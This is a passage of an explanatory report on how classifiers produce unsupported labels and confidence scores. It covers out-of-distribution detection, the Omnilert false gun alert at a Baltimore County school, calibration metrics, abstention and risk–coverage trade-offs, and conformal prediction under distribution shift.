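Newer filters use the network's internal representations instead. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a detector that labels a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96. The paper's filter ignores this confidence and uses the network's representation of the object from a layer before those built only for the detector's own classes, because the later layers don't need to preserve the differences between a giraffe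 and a horse. It then ranks the object's distance from the known classes against the distances of known objects in boxes of similar size. A low rank means that the object doesn't belong to the known classes. The giraffe's rank was 0.002, and a real horse's was 0.92.

Given a random known object and a random unknown one, the filter ranks them correctly 91.5% to 97.5% of the time, depending on the test. Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on how many known objects it rejects, if future known objects resemble the reference ones. No similar bound exists for the unknown objects it accepts. Designers can test their filter on pictures of horses, but they can't collect examples of everything that isn't on the list.

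The defenders are therefore partly right. A rule that rejects blank messages works every time, and further training or a good filter can remove most false detections on the kinds of input that researchers have tried. But each repair is another classifier, which has to determine whether an input belongs and can be wrong with high confidence.

### The gun alert in Baltimore County

A person can also act as the filter. Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, used Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for objects resembling guns. The software flagged Taki Allen, a student, as possibly armed, and on 20 October 2025 police officers pointed guns at him, then handcuffed and searched him. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that they found only a crisp packet.

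Headlines said that the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education gave a slightly different account, also reported by The Baltimore Banner, in which the alert resulted from the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out a little beyond his fingers near his hip. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said that the system had worked as designed, according to the Baltimore Sun (2025). Allen was holding a real object, so the error is more like labelling a car "truck" than detecting a truck on an empty road.

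Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. They also accuse school officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect students from false alerts (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). No court has ruled on these claims.

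The detector's error doesn't explain the armed response by itself, because people had corrected it long before the police arrived. Omnilert's own staff had looked at the image and forwarded it. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
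| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal had not noticed the cancellation. The inspector general found that anyone who enlarged the image on a phone could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The reviewers rejected the software's false alert within two minutes, but it then reached the police anyway. Either better handling of cancellations or a detector that had not flagged Allen's hand would have prevented the search.

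False alerts were routine. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and over two years, fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the school district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that some involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

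Requiring a higher probability before the software raises an alert would reduce these numbers but increase the risk of missing a gun. Omnilert faces another lawsuit over a fatal shooting at a school in Nashville in January 2025, where its software allegedly failed to detect the gunman's weapon. Human review is a reasonable safeguard, provided its result reaches everyone who received the original alert. Fifteen people received the alert about Allen. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people get alerts, and that staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages.

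## Whether a classifier's probabilities can be trusted

Omnilert's software allegedly gave a 90% probability that there was a gun at Kenwood High School. There was no gun, but that doesn't prove the probability wrong, because one in ten alerts at 90% should be false. Testing such probabilities requires a set of forecasts. If the software gave around 90% to most of its alerts, its probabilities were far too high, since very few of the alerts passed on to the school district required a call to the police.

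A classifier's probability can be unfounded because it doesn't match how often such predictions are correct. It can also match on average but have no basis in the particular input, as when a classifier assigns a label to a blank message with a probability of 0.9. Standard calibration measures detect the first problem but can easily miss the second.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

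P(label is correct | stated probability is p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Few predictions share exactly the same probability, so researchers sort them into bins, such as 0.9 to 1.0. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between probability and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number, acc_b is the share of the bin's labels that are correct, and conf_b is the bin's average probability. Suppose the shop checks 100 labels:

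| Average probability | Messages | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.45 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.08. The ECE doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports the average probability minus the accuracy. Here the difference is 0.84 − 0.77 = 0.07, so the classifier is overconfident overall.

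The ECE also changes with the number of bins, and it can make a crude system look better than it is. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a system can get a low ECE by giving every prediction the same high confidence. For example, a classifier that is right 98% of the time and always returns 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01.

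The Brier score needs no bins. It compares every probability with what happened:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c (p_ic − y_ic)²

where p_ic is the probability of label c for message i, and y_ic is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Take the probabilities 0.64 for billing, 0.24 for returns, 0.09 for delivery and 0.03 for account access. If the message is about billing, the score is 0.36² + 0.24² + 0.09² + 0.03², or about 0.20. If it is about a return, the score is about 1.00. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so a poor score doesn't reveal which of them is at fault.

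### Calibrated and uninformative

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and a test gives every patient a 1% probability of having it. The test is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but it is useless for diagnosis because it gives sick and healthy patients the same probability.

A better test might give 160 patients a probability of 50%, and 80 of them are ill. It gives everyone else about 0.2%, and the remaining 20 cases are among them. This test is also perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who examines those 160 patients will find four fifths of the cases. Unlike calibration, the Brier score distinguishes the two tests, at about 0.020 for the useless one and 0.012 for the better one.

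Real classifiers rarely give every input the same probability, but an average can still hide groups for which the probabilities are badly wrong, such as the shop's blank messages. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests language models as content moderators, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, many of which it wrongly flagged. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the models compared, 0.127, but missed the largest share of harmful items.

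Splitting items by the true answer exaggerates such differences because it puts many of a model's mistakes in the same group, so even a perfectly calibrated moderator would look miscalibrated. The shop would learn more from groups it can recognize before knowing the right label, such as very short messages or messages in French. Researchers call calibration within many such groups multicalibration. Yang and colleagues describe a version for language models in which the model itself assigns the yes-or-no attributes used to form the groups. Accuracy within a narrower group is more informative about an individual message, but narrow groups contain few messages, and a group of one brings back the problem of judging a single forecast.

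### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

In principle, training should produce good probabilities. The usual loss for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the right label. If 70% of messages with a certain wording concern billing, the average loss on them is lowest when the classifier gives billing a probability of 0.7.

However, a large network can learn to label nearly all its training examples correctly. After that, it can reduce the loss only by becoming more confident. Raising the right label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss from about 0.105 to 0.010, although the label stays the same. Guo and colleagues observed the effect on test photographs. During one stretch of training, a network's error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss rose because its probabilities had become worse.

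Guo and colleagues also compared an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on photographs of 100 kinds of things. The older network had an ECE of 4.85%. The newer one was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those with weaker limits on the size of their weights, though they don't claim to have shown that these features caused it.

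Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

With the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 to about 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. The order of the labels never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Designers choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples the network didn't train on. This reduced the newer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which also mixes the scores of different labels, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it had too many numbers to fit.

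Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling to a 1958 test of calibration by David Cox. They prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the predicted label. They also point out that if the classifier gets every label right in a small calibration sample, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every top probability into 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of labelling all the messages correctly in a sample of 20. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents the problem.

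Guo and colleagues also assume that the examples used to fit T come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will later be given. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed.

### Encoders on unfamiliar collections

In a comparison of systems that sort texts by emotion, Piccolo and colleagues measured how such a change affects encoders. They trained two multilingual encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on one collection of texts at a time, then tested each on new texts from that collection and on the other collections. The table gives averages before and after temperature scaling with labelled texts from the collection being tested.

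| System | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai, same collection | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| XLM-EMO, same collection | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularisai, other collections | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, other collections | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI's decision endpoint | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
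| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3.5-2B with label scoring | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with label scoring | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |

The encoders were overconfident even on texts from their own collection, and more so elsewhere. Their best temperatures averaged 2.8. With two labels, a temperature of 2.8 turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.84. The best temperature was about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI's endpoint, and 0.8 for Strands Decider, which was slightly underconfident. Piccolo and colleagues had multiplied the weight of rare emotions by up to 147 when training the encoders, but correcting for this didn't improve calibration.

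Temperature scaling brought the encoders' ECE down to between 0.047 and 0.059 when it was fitted on labelled texts from the collection being tested. People who use someone else's classifier usually have no such texts, so Piccolo and colleagues also fitted the temperature on the encoder's own collection and applied it to the others. The ECE was then 0.120 for tabularisai and 0.101 for XLM-EMO, still higher than the decision models' ECE without any adjustment.

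The Brier scores show a loss that recalibration can't repair. After temperature scaling, the encoders' ECE was almost as low on other collections as on their own, but their Brier scores were 0.37 to 0.44 on other collections, compared with about 0.27 on their own. Temperature scaling had lowered the probabilities to match the encoders' lower accuracy, but it couldn't supply the missing information about which emotion each text expressed. The encoders had therefore become somewhat more like the test that gives everyone 1%.

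Piccolo and colleagues fitted each temperature on half of a test set and applied it to the other half, which favours recalibration. A shop that fits a temperature in January and still uses it in December may get less reliable probabilities.

### Five kinds of text classifier

Some kinds of classifier may produce better probabilities than others. Kasa and colleagues compared five kinds, all trained from scratch: an encoder, a masked language model, a decoder with the label before the text, a decoder with the label after it, and a text diffusion model. The diffusion model learns to restore tokens randomly removed from text, and classifies by restoring a missing label.

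They built each kind with 1, 6 and 12 layers. The 12-layer versions had roughly 110 to 160 million parameters. The nine text collections included film reviews, news and tweets, and the training data ranged from 128 examples to the full collection. They repeated each combination three times, for a total of 2,835 experiments.

The encoder led among one-layer networks. With six layers, the diffusion model was best when data was scarce, but the encoder overtook it with more data. With 12 layers, the generative classifiers led when there were few examples, and the masked model was best when there was plenty of data.

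Kasa and colleagues suggest that learning to predict the text as well as the label helps the masked model in much the same way as pretraining. If so, the result may not hold for an encoder like the shop's, which already has that benefit because it starts from BERT's pretrained weights.

Noise changed the ranking. Kasa and colleagues damaged the input texts and recorded how much damage it took to lower each classifier's F1 by 10%. These are the averages for 12 layers and full training data:

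| Classifier | Tokens removed | Tokens replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion | 54.4% | 35.6% |
| Encoder | 51.1% | 32.2% |
| Decoder, label after the text | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Decoder, label before the text | 37.8% | 28.9% |
| Masked language model | 34.4% | 31.1% |

The masked model was the most accurate on clean text but the most sensitive to missing tokens. The diffusion model was the most robust, probably because it is trained to repair damaged text. Random replacements were especially harmful to the decoder that predicts the label last, because it has already processed every wrong token by then.

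The best choice of model changes again when reliable probabilities are needed. On film reviews with five ratings from very negative to very positive, the encoder was well calibrated regardless of how much training data it had, but the masked model needed a lot of data to match it. With little training data, the decoder that puts the label first was better calibrated than the one that puts it last on seven of the nine datasets. The version of the diffusion model that classified best returned no usable probabilities. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and were sometimes worse.

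Kasa and colleagues therefore recommend a small encoder when speed matters, and the 12-layer masked model when data is plentiful and clean. When data is scarce, they recommend the diffusion model if the text is noisy, or the decoder with the label first if another program will use the probabilities.

Kasa and colleagues' favourable view of the encoder's calibration seems to conflict with Piccolo and colleagues' results. The two groups used different pretraining, texts and training schedules, so neither result describes encoders in general. Kasa and colleagues also tested only on texts from the same source as the training data, whereas Piccolo and colleagues' encoders did worst on texts from other sources.

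### Knowing which answers are wrong

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence in them. A model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Its users know the average error rate, but they can't use the confidence scores to decide which answers to doubt.

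The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues report that published methods for language models mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions.

They simulated 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, to show how many right answers are lost when a model withholds every answer below a confidence threshold. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, with an AUROC of 0.71, and then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers. That share would be about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

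The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. Out of 100 questions, the model would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. Lowering that to one in 20 would reduce the number of right answers even further.

The simulation uses only scores and a record of which answers are right, so the same arithmetic applies to a classifier with the same overlap. For the shop's 100 checked labels, a simple method called histogram binning would replace each probability with the accuracy of its bin, giving 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50, and the ECE on those messages would drop to zero. If the shop then accepted only the top group, wrong labels would fall from 23 to 9, but it would also set aside 26 of the 77 right ones. The new probabilities wouldn't help the shop find the nine remaining mistakes. Temperature scaling has a similar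 limit. With two labels, it can't change which of two messages has the higher confidence, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Withholding uncertain answers may still sacrifice fewer right ones with a classifier, since many classifiers make fewer errors to begin with. With the simulation's score distributions, cutting errors from 8% to 5% would mean withholding only about 12% of the right labels. A clerk can also read the messages the shop sets aside, so they aren't lost.

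Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give doubtful answers with suitable hedging instead of withholding them. They call uncertainty faithful when the wording matches the model's internal confidence, and find that the match is weak in current language models. A classifier that returns its softmax probabilities is automatically faithful in this sense, because the probabilities come directly from the network's scores. But a probability of 0.9 for a blank message is also faithful, even though nothing in the message supports it. Yona and colleagues accept that confident errors of this kind would remain and that only better knowledge can reduce them.

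### Encoders against language models

Direct comparisons of encoders and language models give mixed results. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), BERT models with six or more layers had an ECE of about 0.03 when detecting inconsistencies in reports, while a four-layer version had an ECE of 0.165. Like the BERT models, the language models Gemma and Llama gave mostly probabilities near 0 or 1, but their probabilities matched the outcomes much less well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) reports that earlier studies found BERT and RoBERTa better calibrated than the networks Guo and colleagues tested, though not perfectly, and found decoders often overconfident. In contrast, Yang and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3's confidence was better calibrated than that of a BERT model trained for the task.

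Training probably explains more of this than architecture. According to Mattei and Loureiro, language models are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning make their calibration worse. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports that language models often become overconfident when developers fine-tune them to choose among fixed labels, the same kind of training that encoders receive.

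A language model's calibration also depends on how its confidence is measured. *Safety-Flag* found that, for every model tested, the model's own confidence ratings from 1 to 10 were better calibrated than the probabilities of its answer tokens.

Recalibration can also lower the ECE of written confidence, but a lower ECE doesn't necessarily show that the model can tell which of its answers are right. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence on a set of hard factual questions had an ECE of 0.380. Isotonic regression, which replaces the stated numbers with observed accuracies while keeping their order, reduced it to 0.014. But the result for a baseline with random confidence implies that the model answered only about 3% of these questions correctly, so giving every answer a confidence of 3% would also have produced a very low ECE.

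An encoder's probabilities are therefore more reliable than a language model's raw confidence in some settings, mainly when the encoder has been trained on similar inputs and recalibrated on recent labelled examples. The advantage can disappear if the language model is recalibrated too. On texts from the encoders' own collections, Piccolo and colleagues found no clear difference in ECE between recalibrated encoders and recalibrated decision models, one of which runs on GPT-6 Luna. For a shop that uses an encoder trained on another company's messages and has no labels of its own, their results favour the decision models. With either system, the shop would have to check unusual kinds of message separately before relying on a probability of 0.9 for one of them.

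## How to measure hallucination when the outputs are labels or probabilities

The online shop needs a test that includes unusual messages to find out how its classifier handles them. Suppose its clerks read 1,000 recent messages and decide that 800 fit one of the four labels (valid messages) and 200 fit none (strays). The shop then runs the classifier on all 1,000 twice. The first time, the classifier always returns its most probable label. The second time, software passes a message to a clerk whenever the top probability is below a threshold.

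| | With a threshold | Without a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Valid messages with the right label | 665 | 725 |
| Valid messages with a wrong label | 35 | 75 |
| Valid messages passed to a clerk | 100 | 0 |
| Strays with a label | 60 | 200 |
| Strays passed to a clerk | 140 | 0 |

The classifier labels more valid messages correctly without the threshold than with it (90.6% compared with 83.1%), but it also puts wrong labels on more messages in total (275 compared with 95).

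### Four errors to count separately

| Error | Test inputs | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-set output | valid messages and strays | outputs not on the list / all outputs |
| Wrong label where another was right | valid messages | wrong labels / valid messages that got a label |
| Label where none was right | strays | strays that got a label / all strays |
| High confidence without evidence | messages with the evidence removed | labels with a probability of 0.9 or more / all such messages |

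The out-of-set rate is zero for any system with a closed output set, whatever the quality of its labels. The rate can fall while the results get worse. This happens when software restricts a language model to the four labels and its answer to the summer-job enquiry changes from "recruitment" to "account access".

The wrong-label rate is 5% (35/700) with the threshold and 9.4% (75/800) without it. This rate excludes the strays, the inputs that fit no category, and some test sets have none. *CLINC150*, the collection of requests to a digital assistant that Rodrigues and Vas used, does include them, but *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that two earlier studies dropped them, so a system in those studies could have mislabelled every such request without affecting its score.

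The unsupported-label rate measures that mistake. It is 60/200, or 30%, with the threshold and 100% without it. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced the CLINC150 dataset in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. They trained BERT with an extra "out of scope" label and 100 examples of it. BERT correctly labelled 96.9% of the requests that fitted a category but labelled only 40.3% of the others "out of scope", so its unsupported-label rate was 59.7%.

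A classifier can get an unsupported-label rate of zero by passing every message to a clerk. A low rate can also mean that the stray messages in the test were too easy to reject. A recipe, for example, is easier to reject than a job enquiry from a student, which might share words with messages about student accounts. Larson and colleagues therefore collected stray messages that resemble supported requests, such as "create a contact labeled mom", which is close to the supported task of sending a text.

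*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same measure for object detectors, under the name "normalised open set error". It is the number of unknown objects that a detector gives a known label, divided by the number of unknown objects that annotators marked. The paper found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when these resembled known ones, but also mistook them for known ones more often. An average over all unknown objects would hide this, so a test should report results separately for those that resemble known objects and those that don't.

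Measuring high confidence without evidence requires inputs from which someone has deliberately removed the evidence, such as billing messages without the words that show what they are about. If the shop prepares 100 of these and the classifier gives some label a probability of 0.9 or more for 30 of them, the rate is 30%. This includes labels that happen to match the original message, because nothing left in the text supports them. The three other measures miss these lucky guesses.

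A low rate here may only mean that the classifier rarely assigns high confidence to any label, so the shop should run the same test on the intact messages for comparison. Removing words can also leave clues behind, or produce text so odd that the oddness alone lowers the classifier's confidence.

*Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) uses a related measure, the accuracy of predictions with a probability of at least 0.95. It requires this accuracy to reach 95% for each predicted label and each true label, so high accuracy on common labels cannot make up for low accuracy on rare ones. However, a lucky guess counts as a success, and a classifier that rejects everything meets the requirement.

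A low calibration error cannot replace these tests, because it is an average over many predictions. Defining hallucination as a label with zero true probability cannot replace them either, because nobody can observe the true probability.

### Error among answers and coverage

Someone who decides whether to use the classifier may want fewer numbers. The usual pair is coverage, the share of messages that get a label, and the error rate among those labels, often called selective risk:

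coverage = messages with a label / all messages

error among answers = wrong labels / messages with a label

With the threshold, the classifier labels 700 valid messages and 60 strays, so its coverage is 760/1,000, or 76%. Its error rate on those messages is (35 + 60)/760, or 12.5%. Without the threshold, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 27.5%.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, also count every labelled stray as an error, but they calculate coverage from valid inputs only. By their definition, the shop's coverage with the threshold is 700/800, or 87.5%.

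The error among answers also depends on how many strays the shop receives. If only 50 of the 1,000 messages were strays and the classifier handled each kind of message as before, this error would fall from 12.5% to about 6.7%. A vendor could therefore get a lower error from the same classifier by testing it on fewer strays.

A system can also have a very low error rate because it answers almost nothing. *CHASE* (2026) sets the error to zero by convention when a system accepts no inputs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 answers. For example, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes in 40 answers.

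Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error and the coverage. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two imaginary models to show why single scores are misleading. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of all the questions asked, the first gets 0.05% wrong, against 8% for the second, but the second gets 72% right, against 4.95% for the first. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

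The number of wrong answers per question falls even when a system abstains at random. If the shop picked 240 of its 1,000 messages at random and passed them to a clerk, wrong labels would fall from 275 to about 209, but the error rate among the remaining answers would still be about 27.5%. Using the threshold to set aside 240 messages reduces wrong labels to 95.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare systems at the same coverage. They also separate two reasons why one system might have a lower error than another:

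error among answers = r₀/c − G − ((1 − c)/c) × D

Here r₀ is the original system's error rate when it answers every question, and c is the new system's coverage, or the share of questions it answers. G is the number of wrong answers the new system corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, all divided by the number of questions it answers. D is the share of the questions left unanswered by the new system that the original system would have got wrong.

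The shop uses the same classifier with and without the threshold, so G is zero. Of the 240 messages it sets aside, 140 are strays and 40 are valid messages that the classifier would have mislabelled, so D is 180/240, or 75%. The formula gives 0.275/0.76 − (0.24/0.76) × 0.75 = 0.125, which matches the 12.5% found above. If the shop set messages aside at random, D would be about 27.5%.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to examine language models trained with other researchers' methods to say "I don't know". On average, the original model would have got wrong 84.3% of the questions that one such model declined. A filter that checked whether the original model's repeated answers agreed in meaning did about as well, at 84.6%. The trained model still made fewer errors, but mainly because training had improved its answers. These were factual questions, so the result may not carry over to sorting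 messages. It does suggest that a shop should try a threshold before paying for a classifier specially trained to abstain.

Some studies summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average error across all levels of coverage. That average includes levels no shop would choose, such as answering 2% of messages. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage, which is easier to use. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, because many claimed reductions in hallucination come from answering less often and leave the curve unchanged.

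### Putting a price on errors

The curve does not show which threshold to choose, because that depends on how much worse a wrong label is than no label. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that makes this explicit. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

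p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A system therefore does best by answering when its confidence exceeds t and abstaining otherwise.

At t = 0.8, each error costs four points. The shop's totals are:

with the threshold: 665 − 4 × 95 = 285

without the threshold: 725 − 4 × 275 = −375

The shop can work out the penalty from staff time. Suppose a clerk needs one minute to sort a message by hand, while a message that goes to the wrong team takes five minutes of staff time. Compared with sorting every message by hand, a right label saves one minute and a wrong one wastes four, so the classifier saves 285 minutes with the threshold and wastes 375 without it.

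The ranking changes only when the penalty for errors is small. Of the 240 messages that the threshold sets aside, the classifier would have labelled 60 correctly, or 25%, so the threshold gives the higher total whenever t is above 0.25. At t = 0, errors carry no penalty, and the version without a threshold scores higher, by 725 to 665. Ordinary accuracy works this way, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular language-model benchmarks they examined do too, giving no credit for abstaining.

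They say the ideal penalty might reflect the harm an error does in practice, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because the harm depends on the use. They argue that even an arbitrary t is fair if the instructions state it. The harm is much easier to estimate for a classifier with a single job.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of giving abstention its own penalty to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against rejections. It credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the modern treatment in terms of error and coverage. In the simplest case, if a rejection is one fifth as bad as an error, the best rule is to reject any input whose top label has a probability below 0.8. The same threshold applies to the shop, where a rejection takes one minute and an error takes five.

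This rule assumes that labels given a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. That often fails for strays, since no label can be right for them. Larson and colleagues found that a threshold raised the share of strays that BERT recognized from 40.3% to 52.3%. With Rasa NLU, open-source software for building chatbots, a threshold caught 31.2% of strays after training on all the data, but only 1.0% after training on half as many valid examples, and none when some categories had far fewer examples than others. They chose each threshold using a validation set with 3,000 valid requests and only 100 strays, which may have given the strays too little weight.

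Li and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. An input gets a label only if one score indicates that it belongs to the known classes and another indicates that the predicted label is right. They summarize the results with an F1 score, which for the shop would be

F1 = 2 × right labels / (messages with a label + valid messages)

This gives 0.85 with the shop's single threshold (2 × 665/(760 + 800)) and 0.81 without it. In one experiment, a training method called CutMix made an image classifier better at recognizing unfamiliar pictures but made its confidence less useful for detecting errors on familiar ones. Ordinary training scored better on the joint measures.

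The published scores use whichever pair of thresholds gives the best F1 on the evaluation data. A shop has to fix its thresholds beforehand, so it will usually do somewhat worse. The additional score helped mainly with pictures very unlike the training data and added little for pictures similar to it, which are the harder cases.

### Sets of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in a 2005 book, returns a set of labels instead of one. Its guarantee is

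P(the right label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where the user chooses α, for example 0.1 for a 90% guarantee. Researchers call this probability "coverage" too, although it has nothing to do with the share of messages that get an answer.

Suppose the shop has 99 labelled messages that the classifier did not train on. For each one, the shop subtracts the probability the classifier gave the right label from 1, so a high score means the classifier did badly. The shop sorts the scores and takes the 90th lowest, say 0.85. For a new message, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A message with 0.64 for billing, 0.24 for returns, 0.09 for delivery and 0.03 for account access gets the set "billing or returns".

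If the new message comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100, ignoring ties. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. That chance is the same even if the classifier is poor, although the sets will be larger.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that the new message and the earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the kind of message (distribution shift) breaks this assumption. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls such violations "all too common".

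Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured the effect on eight classification tasks from a company's supply-chain records. Lee trained the classifiers on records from before February 2020 and set the conformal cut-offs with records from February to July 2020, aiming for sets that would contain the right label 90% of the time. On later records, after the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the data, the sets contained it between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Coverage fell by 77 percentage points on the worst task and by 0.1 on the best. Standard tests for changes in the data flagged all eight tasks, so they did not show which guarantees had failed.

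The guarantee can also fail when the frequency of each label changes, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) showed with images of tissue samples. It also failed on images from clinics that supplied no training data. Choosing new cut-offs with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored the guarantee, but each new setting would need its own labelled images.

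No set made from the four labels can contain the right answer for a stray. If a fifth of messages are strays, coverage over all messages cannot exceed 80%. A shop that sets its cut-off using only valid messages, and gets exactly 90% coverage on them, will then get 72% overall. The classifier would also appear certain about the summer-job enquiry, because a probability of 0.9 for "account access" would give it a set containing only that label.

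In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that standard methods can have lower coverage than intended even when the data are exchangeable, because new labels may keep appearing. In one of their examples, the next item has a 50% chance of having a new label, so coverage is at most 50%, below the 90% target. Their method restores the coverage guarantee by adding a "joker", which stands for every unseen label, to the prediction set when necessary.

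To decide when to add the joker, the simplest version of the method counts the labels that have occurred exactly once. With n labelled items and M₁ such labels, it calculates

(M₁ + 1)/(n + 1)

and includes the joker when this is large enough. The reasoning resembles Kalai and Vempala's about birthdays that appear once in the training data. If the shop's clerks wrote down the exact subject of 1,000 messages and 49 subjects occurred only once, the result would be about 5%, roughly the chance that the next message has a new subject. Other versions also use the content of the message, which the shop would need in order to tell a job enquiry from a billing question.

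Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin classifier used on patients who are 95% white and 5% black. It could meet a 90% guarantee with 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients. In their test on seven skin conditions, the sets included the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, the most dangerous condition.

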